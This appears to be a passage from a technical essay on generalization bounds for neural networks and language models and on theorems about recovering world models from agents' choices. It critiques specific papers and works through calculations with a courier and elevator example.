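With so many tokens, rounding the weights of an ordinary network gives a better bound than the more extreme compression of training in a subspace. At 2 bits per weight, describing the weights adds about 6 percentage points to the error bound for the smallest LLaMA2 model, 9 for the middle one and 20 for the largest (own calculation). The larger models fit the text better, but not by enough to offset these larger additions.

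To check that the bounds reflected more than simple word statistics, Lotfi and colleagues also computed them for Markov chains, which predict the next token from the frequencies of short sequences. The best chain used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four preceding tokens, the chain's table was so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits, while a GPT-2 limited to the same four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits.

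A bound that counts dependent tokens guarantees less. It covers the model's average loss when the next token is redrawn after each context in the training text, but not its loss on new contexts. If a training document contains "the elevator is out of" followed by "order", the bound concerns what might follow those same words on another occasion. Where only one continuation is possible, redrawing gives the same token, so a model could do well there by memorizing it.

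Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts leave the next token open, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't get a low loss on redrawn tokens by memorizing alone. For four sizes of GPT-2, they also estimated the quantity that the theorem bounds, using LLaMA2 to redraw the tokens. It correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other language tasks. But when four models improve steadily with size, their accuracy will correlate with almost anything else that does so, and the bounds worsened as accuracy improved. For GPT-2 models of about 124, 355 and 774 million weights, accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage was 46%, 55% and 60%, while the bounds were 7.61, 8.50 and 10.47 bits.

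The restriction to known contexts matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from an existing protein sequence and ask which changes to make. For models trained on antibody sequences, the bounds on next-token error were between 19% and 32%, compared with a 97% error rate for guessing.

### The model that has the guarantee

The 2024 paper's main criticism of the 2023 bounds is that they held only for GPT-2 variants that wrote ungrammatical text, which Lotfi and colleagues had already acknowledged. The compressed model with the best bound had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on new text, compared with 4.35 for the normally trained model. A loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens, and 4.35 bits to choosing among about 20 (own calculation).

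The quantized models of 2024 write good text, but they are different models from the originals. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that nothing limits how much a compressed copy can differ from the original network, so a tight bound for the copy may be uninformative about the original.

With enough data, one can avoid the objection by counting every bit of the unrounded network. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for storing such models, describing the smallest LLaMA2 model would add 18 percentage points to the error bound instead of 6. The bound for the unrounded network would be about 59% (own calculation), compared with 47.5% for the rounded copy. Smoothing doesn't affect this measure because it never changes which token the model ranks first. For the largest model, the bound would be about 95%,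 which is below 99.99% but of little use.

Than and Phan propose a bound that needs no compression. They divide the space of images into 200 regions without using the trained network or its training images, for example by clustering a separate set of images. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how the training images are spread over the regions. They computed it for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights. The bounds were between 30% and 56%, depending on the network and the regions, and the test errors were between 12% and 30%.

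The added term is the same for all 30 networks, 26.5 percentage points with the best choice of regions (own calculation, allowing for some rows of the published table that seem out of order). A network's bound therefore depends only on its training error. The bound is lower for a vision transformer with a test error of 20.3% than for a convolutional network with 15.6%, because the transformer fits its training images slightly better.

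The theorem can't hold as stated (own reasoning), because it allows the network to depend on the training images in any way. For example, a network could store every training image with its label and answer "goldfish" to everything else. Its training error would be zero, so the formula would give a bound of 26.5%, but the network would be wrong on nearly all new images. The random-label experiment of Dziugaite and Roy shows that real networks can come close to this.

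The proof seems to go wrong where it treats the trained network as fixed and its training images as a fresh sample. That step is valid for a network chosen in advance, but for such a network the single-model formula gives a much tighter bound, adding only 0.1 points for 1.28 million images (own calculation). Unless someone repairs the proof, the 30 numbers are not guarantees.

Than and Phan also report that one part of their theory, a weighted sum of a network's errors in the different regions, has a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. They computed both quantities from the labeled ImageNet validation set, so a high correlation is unsurprising.

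Bazinet and colleagues (2026) and Göring and colleagues (2026) add a measured rate of disagreement to the bound. Their methods are better attempts at covering the original network.

### The agent that takes the test

Compressing an agent wouldn't tighten the world-model bound, because the bound has no term for description length. But the guarantee may still apply to a different system from the one the experimenter meant to test. Few existing agents accept goals written as expressions that list every possible order of successes and failures, so someone has to translate the bets into language the agent understands and translate its answers back. The regret and the recovered model are then those of the agent and translator combined (own reasoning).

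If the courier can't read the bets and a colleague who rides the elevator every day explains them, the courier's good answers might come from the colleague's hints. Similarly, a language model's prompt could contain a record of past transitions, or the surrounding software could calculate binomial probabilities. The combined system might then have low regret even though the model by itself contains little information about the environment.

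Nayebi includes the translation in his definition for partly observed environments. His agents have an extra output, a "report bit", which declares a bet and has no effect on the environment. He argues that this loses no generality, since any agent could commit itself internally to one of two plans before acting. This is reasonable for a theorem about which agents can exist. An existing agent has no such output, though, and training it to use one on these bets could teach it the transition probabilities.

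Measuring how often the compressed and original agents disagree could in principle extend the guarantee to the original agent, as it does for networks. If two agents answer 5% of the bets differently, the models that Nayebi's method recovers from them differ by at most about 0.05 on average (own calculation). In an environment with 20 states, a difference of 0.05 is as large as the average error from predicting a probability of 0 for every transition, so the disagreement would have to be far below 5% for the guarantee to be useful.

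The disagreement is hard to measure. Two networks can be compared by showing them the same image, but an agent that can't read bets gives no answers to compare. An experimenter could check that the translated and untranslated agents behave alike on ordinary goals, such as reaching the third floor, but this wouldn't show what the original agent knows about the elevator's reliability. Bets that offer one run of successes or one run of failures would help, because a person can state them in a sentence, so an agent that follows plain instructions might not need a translator.

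### Coarser outcomes

Counting tokens instead of documents gave tighter bounds because it changed what was being bounded. A necessity theorem could likewise concern something less detailed than every transition probability. An experimenter can group next states, since the goals of Richens and colleagues can count any set of states as success. Nayebi's tests also allow any event defined on the agent's observations.

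Grouping next states can greatly reduce the required depth. With 1,000 equally likely next states and a regret of at most 0.04, the bound improves on predicting 0 only at depths of 2,083 or more. If the experimenter sorts the states into ten groups of 100, each group has a probability of 0.1 and a depth of 21 is enough (own calculation). The recovered model then gives the chance of landing in each group, which may be all that a planner needs.

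Grouping the starting states is riskier (own reasoning). Suppose the ground floor has an east elevator that works 90% of the time and a west elevator that works half the time, and the experimenter treats them as one. The courier bets on whether at most 7 of 10 rides will succeed. If the courier bets "at most", taking the west elevator every time wins with probability 0.95. If the courier bets "more than", taking the east elevator every time wins with probability 0.93 (own calculation). Both bets are good, so the choice reveals almost nothing. The proof needs the two chances of winning to add up to 1, which requires every state in a starting group to have the same transition probabilities to the groups of next states.

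A planner that looks several steps ahead must start its second prediction from the outcome of its first. If the first prediction gives only a group, the planner needs probabilities that start from groups, so coarse outcomes are most useful for one-step predictions.

### Models of only some transitions

The other way to ask for less is to leave out transitions that don't matter to the agent. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of this kind in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They define an affordance as a pair of a state and an action in which the action reliably has its intended result. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the robot hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. An action can be a whole maneuver, such as moving the red block to a given position.

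Their theorem concerns deterministic agents and gives transition probabilities only for the afforded pairs. It also relaxes the condition on regret by letting the agent exceed the limit δ on some tasks, provided this happens with probability at most β on each task, independently of the others. Regret here is the best chance of success minus the agent's, not the fraction by which the agent falls short.

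Because some declarations may be wrong, the outsider can't rely on the first switch from "more than" to "at most". The outsider instead picks the switching point that contradicts the fewest declarations. For N trials, the chance that the resulting estimate is off by φ + ε or more is at most

ρ^(Nε) / (1−ρ), where φ = ½√( (1+δ) / (N(1−δ)) ) and ρ = 2√(β(1−β)).

Khetarpal and colleagues state this with the goal depth n in place of N, but in their proof n is the number of trials, and N trials need a goal depth of 2N+1.

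With 50 trials, a regret limit of 0.2 and β = 0.05, φ is 0.087, and the error is below about 0.17 with 95% confidence. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives 0.079 for an agent that never exceeds a limit of 0.2 (own calculation). A partial model is therefore no more accurate about any one transition, but it has fewer transitions to test. If only two of five actions are affordances in each of 20 states, the outsider must recover 800 probabilities instead of 2,000.

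The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful because an agent's mistakes tend to cluster. In bets on 100 trials, the courier who puts the elevator's reliability at 65% instead of 70% exceeds a regret limit of 0.2 at four thresholds, 65 to 68. That is about 4% of the 101 thresholds, but if each bet failed independently with that probability, those four would all fail only about once in 400,000 cases (own calculation).

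The theorem also has to beat a stricter trivial baseline than it seems to. An afforded action does what it is meant to do, so someone who knows which actions are afforded already knows roughly how they turn out. If "afforded" means a success rate of at least 95%, a guess of 97.5% is never off by more than 2.5 percentage points. At a regret limit of 0.2, φ stays above 0.025 until N reaches 600. Keeping the factor P(1−P), which the proof drops only in its last line, lowers this to about 115 trials (own calculation).

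Partial models have a clearer advantage when an agent uses them to plan. If a task requires a particular sequence of five actions, chosen from ten possible actions, random search takes 100,000 attempts on average. With three afforded actions it takes 243 (own calculation). If the list of afforded actions omits one that the task needs, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the omitted actions a small probability. They prove that, for sequences of length L, an adaptive version needs at most e(2L+3) times as many attempts as the best choice of that probability, which is about 35 times as many for five actions.

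Khetarpal and colleagues tested planning with partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together, with a language model predicting the result of each action. With three blocks and a limit of four simulated searches, planning with the full model never found a rewarding state. When a language model first listed the afforded actions, planning found one after 2.75 searches on average, and the robot finished in five steps. With a correct list written by the researchers, the robot took two steps. These are averages over only four runs. The experiment supports the use of partial models for planning, but it doesn't test the necessity theorem, because they supplied the language model as a world model and did not try to recover one from an agent's choices.

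## Informative numbers and explanation

A bound can be tight without explaining why a network generalizes. The tightest guarantee usually comes from testing the network on held-out images. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* calls this an after-the-fact measurement that gives little insight into why an algorithm does or doesn't generalize. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) calls such a test "essentially silent" as a theory, because its result depends on every detail of the weights and the data. The VC dimension depends on very few details, but it wrongly predicts how changing a network's width and depth affects its error. The paper concludes that a satisfactory theory must lie between these extremes.

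### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five properties that an explanatory bound should have. It should be small, vary with the network's width and depth in the same way as the error, apply to the network that ordinary training produces, and increase with the proportion of random training labels. It should also shrink with more training data at the same rate as the error. No bound they knew of had all of the first four. Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bound, for example, applies only to a randomized network, and it is worse for their largest network than for their first, although the largest has a lower test error.

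To check the fifth property, Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks on different numbers of MNIST digits. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training images, while two well-known bounds rose in proportion to m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by about 63% and made the bounds nearly five times as large (own calculation). The bounds contain the distance the weights move in training and the product of the layers' spectral norms, both of which grew with the amount of data. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

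Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all such bounds. It requires training and test error to be close for every model in a class at once. They show that it can fail even if the class contains only models that training would produce, all with very low test error.

In their simplest example, a few coordinates of each input carry the label and many others are noise. Training adds each example to the classifier's weights or subtracts it, depending on its label. On a training example, the label coordinates contribute 4 to the score in favor of the right class, and the noise contributes about 32 because the weights contain that example's own noise. On a new example, the label coordinates still contribute 4, but the noise nearly cancels out. With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, the classifier is wrong on about 4 new examples in 100,000 (own calculation).

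If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example and nothing else changes, the noise contributes −32, the score is −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed data set was as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a small share of unlucky data sets, but they must be the same ones for every classifier, so it can't exclude each classifier's own reversed set. It must therefore hold even when the error is 100% on the data and almost zero on new examples, which makes it nearly vacuous.

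They found the same effect in a neural network that separates points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. The network did well on new points, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every one.

In these cases, error is higher on the data than on new examples, which isn't a problem for someone who only wants an upper limit on test error. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques bound the difference in both directions, and prove that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples. Their result doesn't rule out informative bounds for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. They conjecture that ordinary training finds a solution that is simple on a large scale but has fine irregularities specific to the training data. Compressing or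 randomizing a network may remove these irregularities, which would explain why the informative bounds apply to modified networks.

### Ranking thousands of networks

A bound that is far too large might still show which of two networks will generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. With repetitions and a second data set, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training every network at the same loss, so that differences in training loss couldn't be used to predict which would generalize better.

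Jiang and colleagues compared how each of 40 measures ranked the networks with how the generalization gap, the difference between test and training error, ranked them. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree, 0 is chance, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. A single correlation across all networks can mislead, because a measure that captured only depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.36. So they also calculated correlations while changing one setting at a time and averaged them over the seven settings, which lowers that measure's score to 0.11.

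| Measure | Average correlation | Lowest correlation for any one setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.43 | −0.91 (depth) |
| Number of weights | −0.15 | −0.91 (depth) |
| Path norm | 0.31 | 0.05 (learning rate) |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.36 | −0.09 (width) |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.52 | 0.15 (dropout) |
| True gap, known to within about 2 percentage points | 0.49 | 0.36 (width) |

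The sharpness measure depends on how far the weights can move, relative to their size, before the training error rises noticeably. On average, it ranks networks by generalization gap about as well as an estimate of each gap that is typically off by 2 percentage points. The spectral bound usually ranks them in the wrong order.

Jiang and colleagues warn that even a good correlation between a measure and the generalization gap may not be causal, because changing a setting may alter both even if the measure has no effect on the gap.

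Dziugaite and colleagues object to the averaging. They argue that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, so a measure should work for every change under study. They tested 24 measures in over 1.6 million comparisons between networks that differed in one setting, discarding pairs whose generalization gaps were too close to tell apart. Each measure always ranked the networks in the wrong order for at least one change of setting. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Changes in depth and width were much harder to predict, although some PAC-Bayes measures worked for many of them.

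A generalization bound can also be right for reasons that don't carry over to a new situation. For support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, one can prove a bound proportional to the length of the weight vector. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves every classification unchanged but makes the bound ten times as large, so the length is informative only while the standard training rule sets it.

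### Limits on every measure

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* proves that no measure can be tight for every combination of data and training algorithm when the model class is large enough to fit arbitrary labels. Suppose there are 1,000 possible images, the labels could be anything, and the training set contains 500 of the images. One algorithm always outputs the same model, which is right about all 1,000. Another fits the training labels and fills in the rest arbitrarily. It produces the same model, but this time the model is wrong about half of the unseen images. The model and training set are the same in both cases, so a measure based on them has the same value. But the test error is 0 in the first case and 25% in the second, so the measure must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

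The measure could also take the training algorithm into account, but this only partly helps, because an algorithm that learns some kinds of problem well will produce the same confident result on some problems where it is wrong. In one family of problems with 11 labels, nobody can estimate the accuracy of certain algorithms to within 45 percentage points with more than 60% confidence. Choosing at random between the two possible error rates gives 50%.

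The paper recommends that anyone who proposes a bound specify the data distributions or training algorithms for which it should be tight. It acknowledges other views, including the view that uniform tightness doesn't matter because one can compute a bound for a particular network and check whether it is tight.

This impossibility result concerns estimates computed from the training data and the trained model. It doesn't apply to the world-model theorem, because regret depends on how the agent performs in the true environment (own reasoning). Measuring regret is already a kind of hold-out test, and the theorem converts the result into a limit on the error of the recovered model.

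### The case for compression

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, argue that compression alone can explain many of the generalization properties of neural networks. Their bound for CIFAR-10, with a prior that ignores the data, is 58.2%. Three years later, García-Pérez and colleagues called a higher bound, 73.8%, the first informative one for neural networks on that task.

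Lotfi and colleagues' main evidence is how the bounds change when they alter the data or the network. Convolutional networks generalize better on images than fully connected ones, and they also compress better and their bounds are lower, even with the same number of weights. When the researchers scrambled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutional networks exploit, the convolutional network lost its advantage and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. With shuffled labels, neither network could be both small and accurate, and all the bounds were 100%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%, consistent with the usual benefit of such pretraining.

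Lotfi and colleagues also used the bounds to test whether the randomness of training on small batches helps networks generalize, as many researchers think. The best bounds were almost the same with and without it, at 11.6% and 11.2% on MNIST, and 74.7% and 75.3% for a network on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the randomness may help but isn't needed to understand why networks generalize.

"PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization" rejects bounds with learned priors as explanations, even though its own learned-prior bounds are much lower than those with fixed priors, reaching 16.6% on CIFAR-10. A bound with a learned prior covers only the change from the prior to the final network. If almost all the learning happens while training the prior, the bound explains almost none of it, so the hold-out objection applies to explanation too.

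Their bounds do get one important comparison wrong, as they acknowledge. They favor networks with fewer weights, although larger ones tend to generalize better.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, raise a different objection to the compression bounds. With more training data, the compressed network's training error rose until it was close to its test error, while its description length hardly changed. They conclude that the bound mostly measures the quality of the compression, since the original networks fit their training data almost perfectly. The constant description length is weaker evidence against the bounds than the high training error (own reasoning), because Zhang and Louis seem to have fixed the size of the random subspace in each test, and with it how many numbers the description contains. Lotfi and colleagues instead choose the size that gives the best bound. But the high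 training error is a real difference between the compressed network and the original, whose behavior needs explaining.

Zhang and Louis also find that many other measures are fragile. For a 50-layer network trained on images of clothing, the path norm ranged from about 0.1 to more than 100,000 depending on the optimizer and learning rate, while the test error barely changed. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was more stable but had nearly the same value for MNIST, the clothing images and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. They prefer a bound based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data. This bound ranks the three data sets correctly by difficulty and decreases with more data, as the error does. But it doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it can't explain why one training method works better than another.

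### Predicting differences between agents

These disputes suggest that an explanation should predict how the result differs between cases without relying on a measurement of that result. Hold-out bounds differ between cases, but they rely on such a measurement. Compression bounds meet the standard when the structure of the data changes, but not when the size of the network changes.

The world-model theorem does badly on this test for the agents in the 20-state experiment (own reasoning). It gives them all the same infinite bound, although the models recovered from the least trained agents had errors up to five times as large as those from the most trained. The bound can also change in the wrong direction, like the bounds Nagarajan and Kolter studied. This happened when the courier who thinks the elevator works 65% of the time went from 50 trials to 200.

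The agents that handled deeper goals had more accurate models, but they had also trained longer, and training time is the kind of hidden common cause that Jiang and colleagues warn about.

The formula also predicts that the error is proportional to √(P(1−P)), so a transition with a probability of 0.5 should have an error 1.67 times as large as one with a probability of 0.1. But an agent that estimates probabilities from a fixed number of observations has the same pattern of errors whatever its goals, so finding the pattern would not support the theorem's account of where the model comes from.

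A better experiment would train pairs of agents on the same records of the environment, one to reach one-step goals and the other to reach goals of depth 50, without giving either an explicit model. If goal depth matters, the second agent should have the more accurate recoverable model. This would test whether the theorem explains the models that trained agents have. It wouldn't test the theorem itself, which only rules out an agent with low regret on deep bets and an inaccurate recoverable model. An agent trained on one-step goals might still learn an accurate model, for example because of its training method.

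### Asking the agent directly

The counterpart of a hold-out bound is to ask the agent for its predictions and score them (own reasoning). For example, an outsider can ask the courier how often the elevator works, then watch some rides to check the answer.

Scoring a probability takes some care because a single ride either works or doesn't. Suppose the courier says 0.65. The outsider watches two separate rides, counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, subtracts each outcome from 0.65, and multiplies the two differences. The product is 0.1225 if both rides work, −0.2275 if only one does, and 0.4225 if neither does. If the true probability is 0.7, the average product is 0.0025, which is the square of the courier's error of 0.05. The outsider doesn't need to know the true probability for the product to equal the squared error on average.

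In a large environment, the outsider can score randomly chosen transitions. With about 23,400 pairs of tries, the average squared error is at most 0.01 above the average product, with 95% confidence. If the predictions are perfect, this guarantees an average error of at most about 0.1. A similar guarantee from Nayebi's theorem took 15,000 plays of bets on 400 trials, or up to 6 million tries, compared with about 47,000 for the direct method (own calculation). The direct method also doesn't require the agent to handle deep goals or the outsider to know the best possible success rate.

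The theorem applies to agents that output only actions and can't state a probability. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because few existing agents accept the bets either, and one that understands a bet on ten rides can probably understand a question about one. More importantly, an agent trained only to reach goals has no reason to answer questions accurately. A courier might say the elevator works 65% of the time but act as though it works 70% of the time, and the bets would reveal the 70% that guides its choices.

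The theorem also covers agents that nobody has questioned, including ones that don't exist yet. Scoring one courier's predictions doesn't show whether another courier could do equally well without knowing how reliable the elevator is. The theorem implies that no courier could, provided that doing well includes winning the bets. The theorem is therefore more useful for deciding whether to build an agent without a world model than for checking whether a particular agent has one.

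### Whether the bets already contain the answer

A bet on whether the elevator will work at most 7 times in 10 is close to a question about how often it works. The theorem assumes low regret on such bets for every transition and concludes that the agent's choices reveal every transition probability. One could object that the premise nearly contains the conclusion.

The conclusion of a valid proof never contains more than its premises, so the objection has to be about whether anyone would accept the premise without already accepting the conclusion. Someone who has seen a courier win bets on the elevator at every threshold doesn't need a theorem to believe that the courier's choices reflect the elevator's reliability. Someone who has only seen the courier make deliveries has reason to believe the courier is competent, but not necessarily at bets.

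The theorem is still more than a restatement. One-step goals also depend on transition probabilities, but Richens and colleagues prove that perfect performance on all such goals doesn't determine any of those probabilities. It took a proof to show that either-or goals with repeated tries are enough to determine them, and how quickly the error shrinks.

A common reply to the objection is that a few goals are enough, since the proof for deterministic agents uses only two bets for each probability it recovers. This strengthens the theorem, but it also strengthens the objection (own reasoning), because the part of the premise that the proof uses looks even more like a questionnaire about transitions. The other goals make the agent general, but the proof doesn't use them.

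Nayebi remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test, which helps explain why. If two environments call for the same choices on every goal, an agent can choose perfectly in both without telling them apart. Any theorem that recovers the elevator's reliability must therefore assume that the agent is competent at some goal whose best choice depends on that reliability. The premise of such a theorem will always contain the conclusion to some extent, and theorems can differ only in how ordinary the goals are.

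Some ordinary goals work like bets. Suppose a manager must decide each morning whether to book a van, which is the right choice only if the elevator fails more than 5 times in the day's 20 rides. If a manager with no regret books the van, the elevator must work at most 72% of the time (own calculation). Anyone who keeps stock or plans staffing makes decisions of this kind. But each decision shows only whether a probability is above or below one threshold, and most transitions never matter to such a decision. The objection is therefore most serious for arguments that infer a complete world model from an agent's success at ordinary tasks, and less serious for claims about the few transitions on which those tasks depend.

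### Three senses of having a model

The claim that an agent has a world model can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence (own reasoning).

| Sense | What it means for the courier | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | An outsider can work out the 0.7 from the courier's choices | The necessity theorems; extracting a model from the agent's choices |
| Represented | Something inside the courier stands for the elevator's reliability | Examining the agent's internal activations; the length of the agent's shortest description |
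| Used in planning | The courier consults that estimate when choosing a route | Changing the estimate and watching whether the routes change |

A model can be recoverable from an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't represent it as a set of probabilities. The courier, for example, carries a card listing the right first move for every bet. An agent can also represent a model that isn't recoverable, if it plans so badly that its choices reveal little about the model.

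An agent's description length can provide some evidence about what it stores. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a card with a separate answer to every bet on 50 trials takes 102,000 bits, while a list of the 2,000 switching points takes about 11,300 (own calculation). An agent that answers all the bets correctly but compresses to 50,000 bits can't be storing the answers one by one. If it also handles bets on 10, 20 and 100 trials, it would need a separate list of switching points for each length, but one list of transition probabilities would work for all of them. A short description of such an agent would suggest that it stores something like probabilities. A network with millions of weights would have to compress very well for this argument to apply.

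Reading a world model from a network's activations is more direct, but the reader, itself a trained model, may be computing the answer itself. A researcher can check this by training the same kind of reader on the agent's inputs alone. If this second reader does equally well, the activations add little.

Evidence about planning requires an intervention. Suppose a researcher finds the number inside the courier that seems to stand for the elevator's reliability and changes it from 0.7 to 0.1. If the courier starts taking the stairs, the number influences the route, but if only the answers to bets change, it doesn't. A less invasive test is to break the elevator. After several failed rides, a courier who plans with a model should change every route that involves the elevator, including routes not tried since it broke, whereas a courier with a card of fixed answers would need a new card to change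 its routes.

The 20-state experiment provides evidence only about whether a model is recoverable, because its agents were built to represent and use their estimates. Khetarpal and colleagues supplied the model in their robot-arm experiment, so it provides evidence only about the model's use.

No theorem about behavior alone can show that an agent plans with a model. For any agent that plans, a lookup table could list the action the agent would take for each history and goal. The table would have the same policy and regret as the agent, so a theorem whose premises concern only regret applies equally to both.
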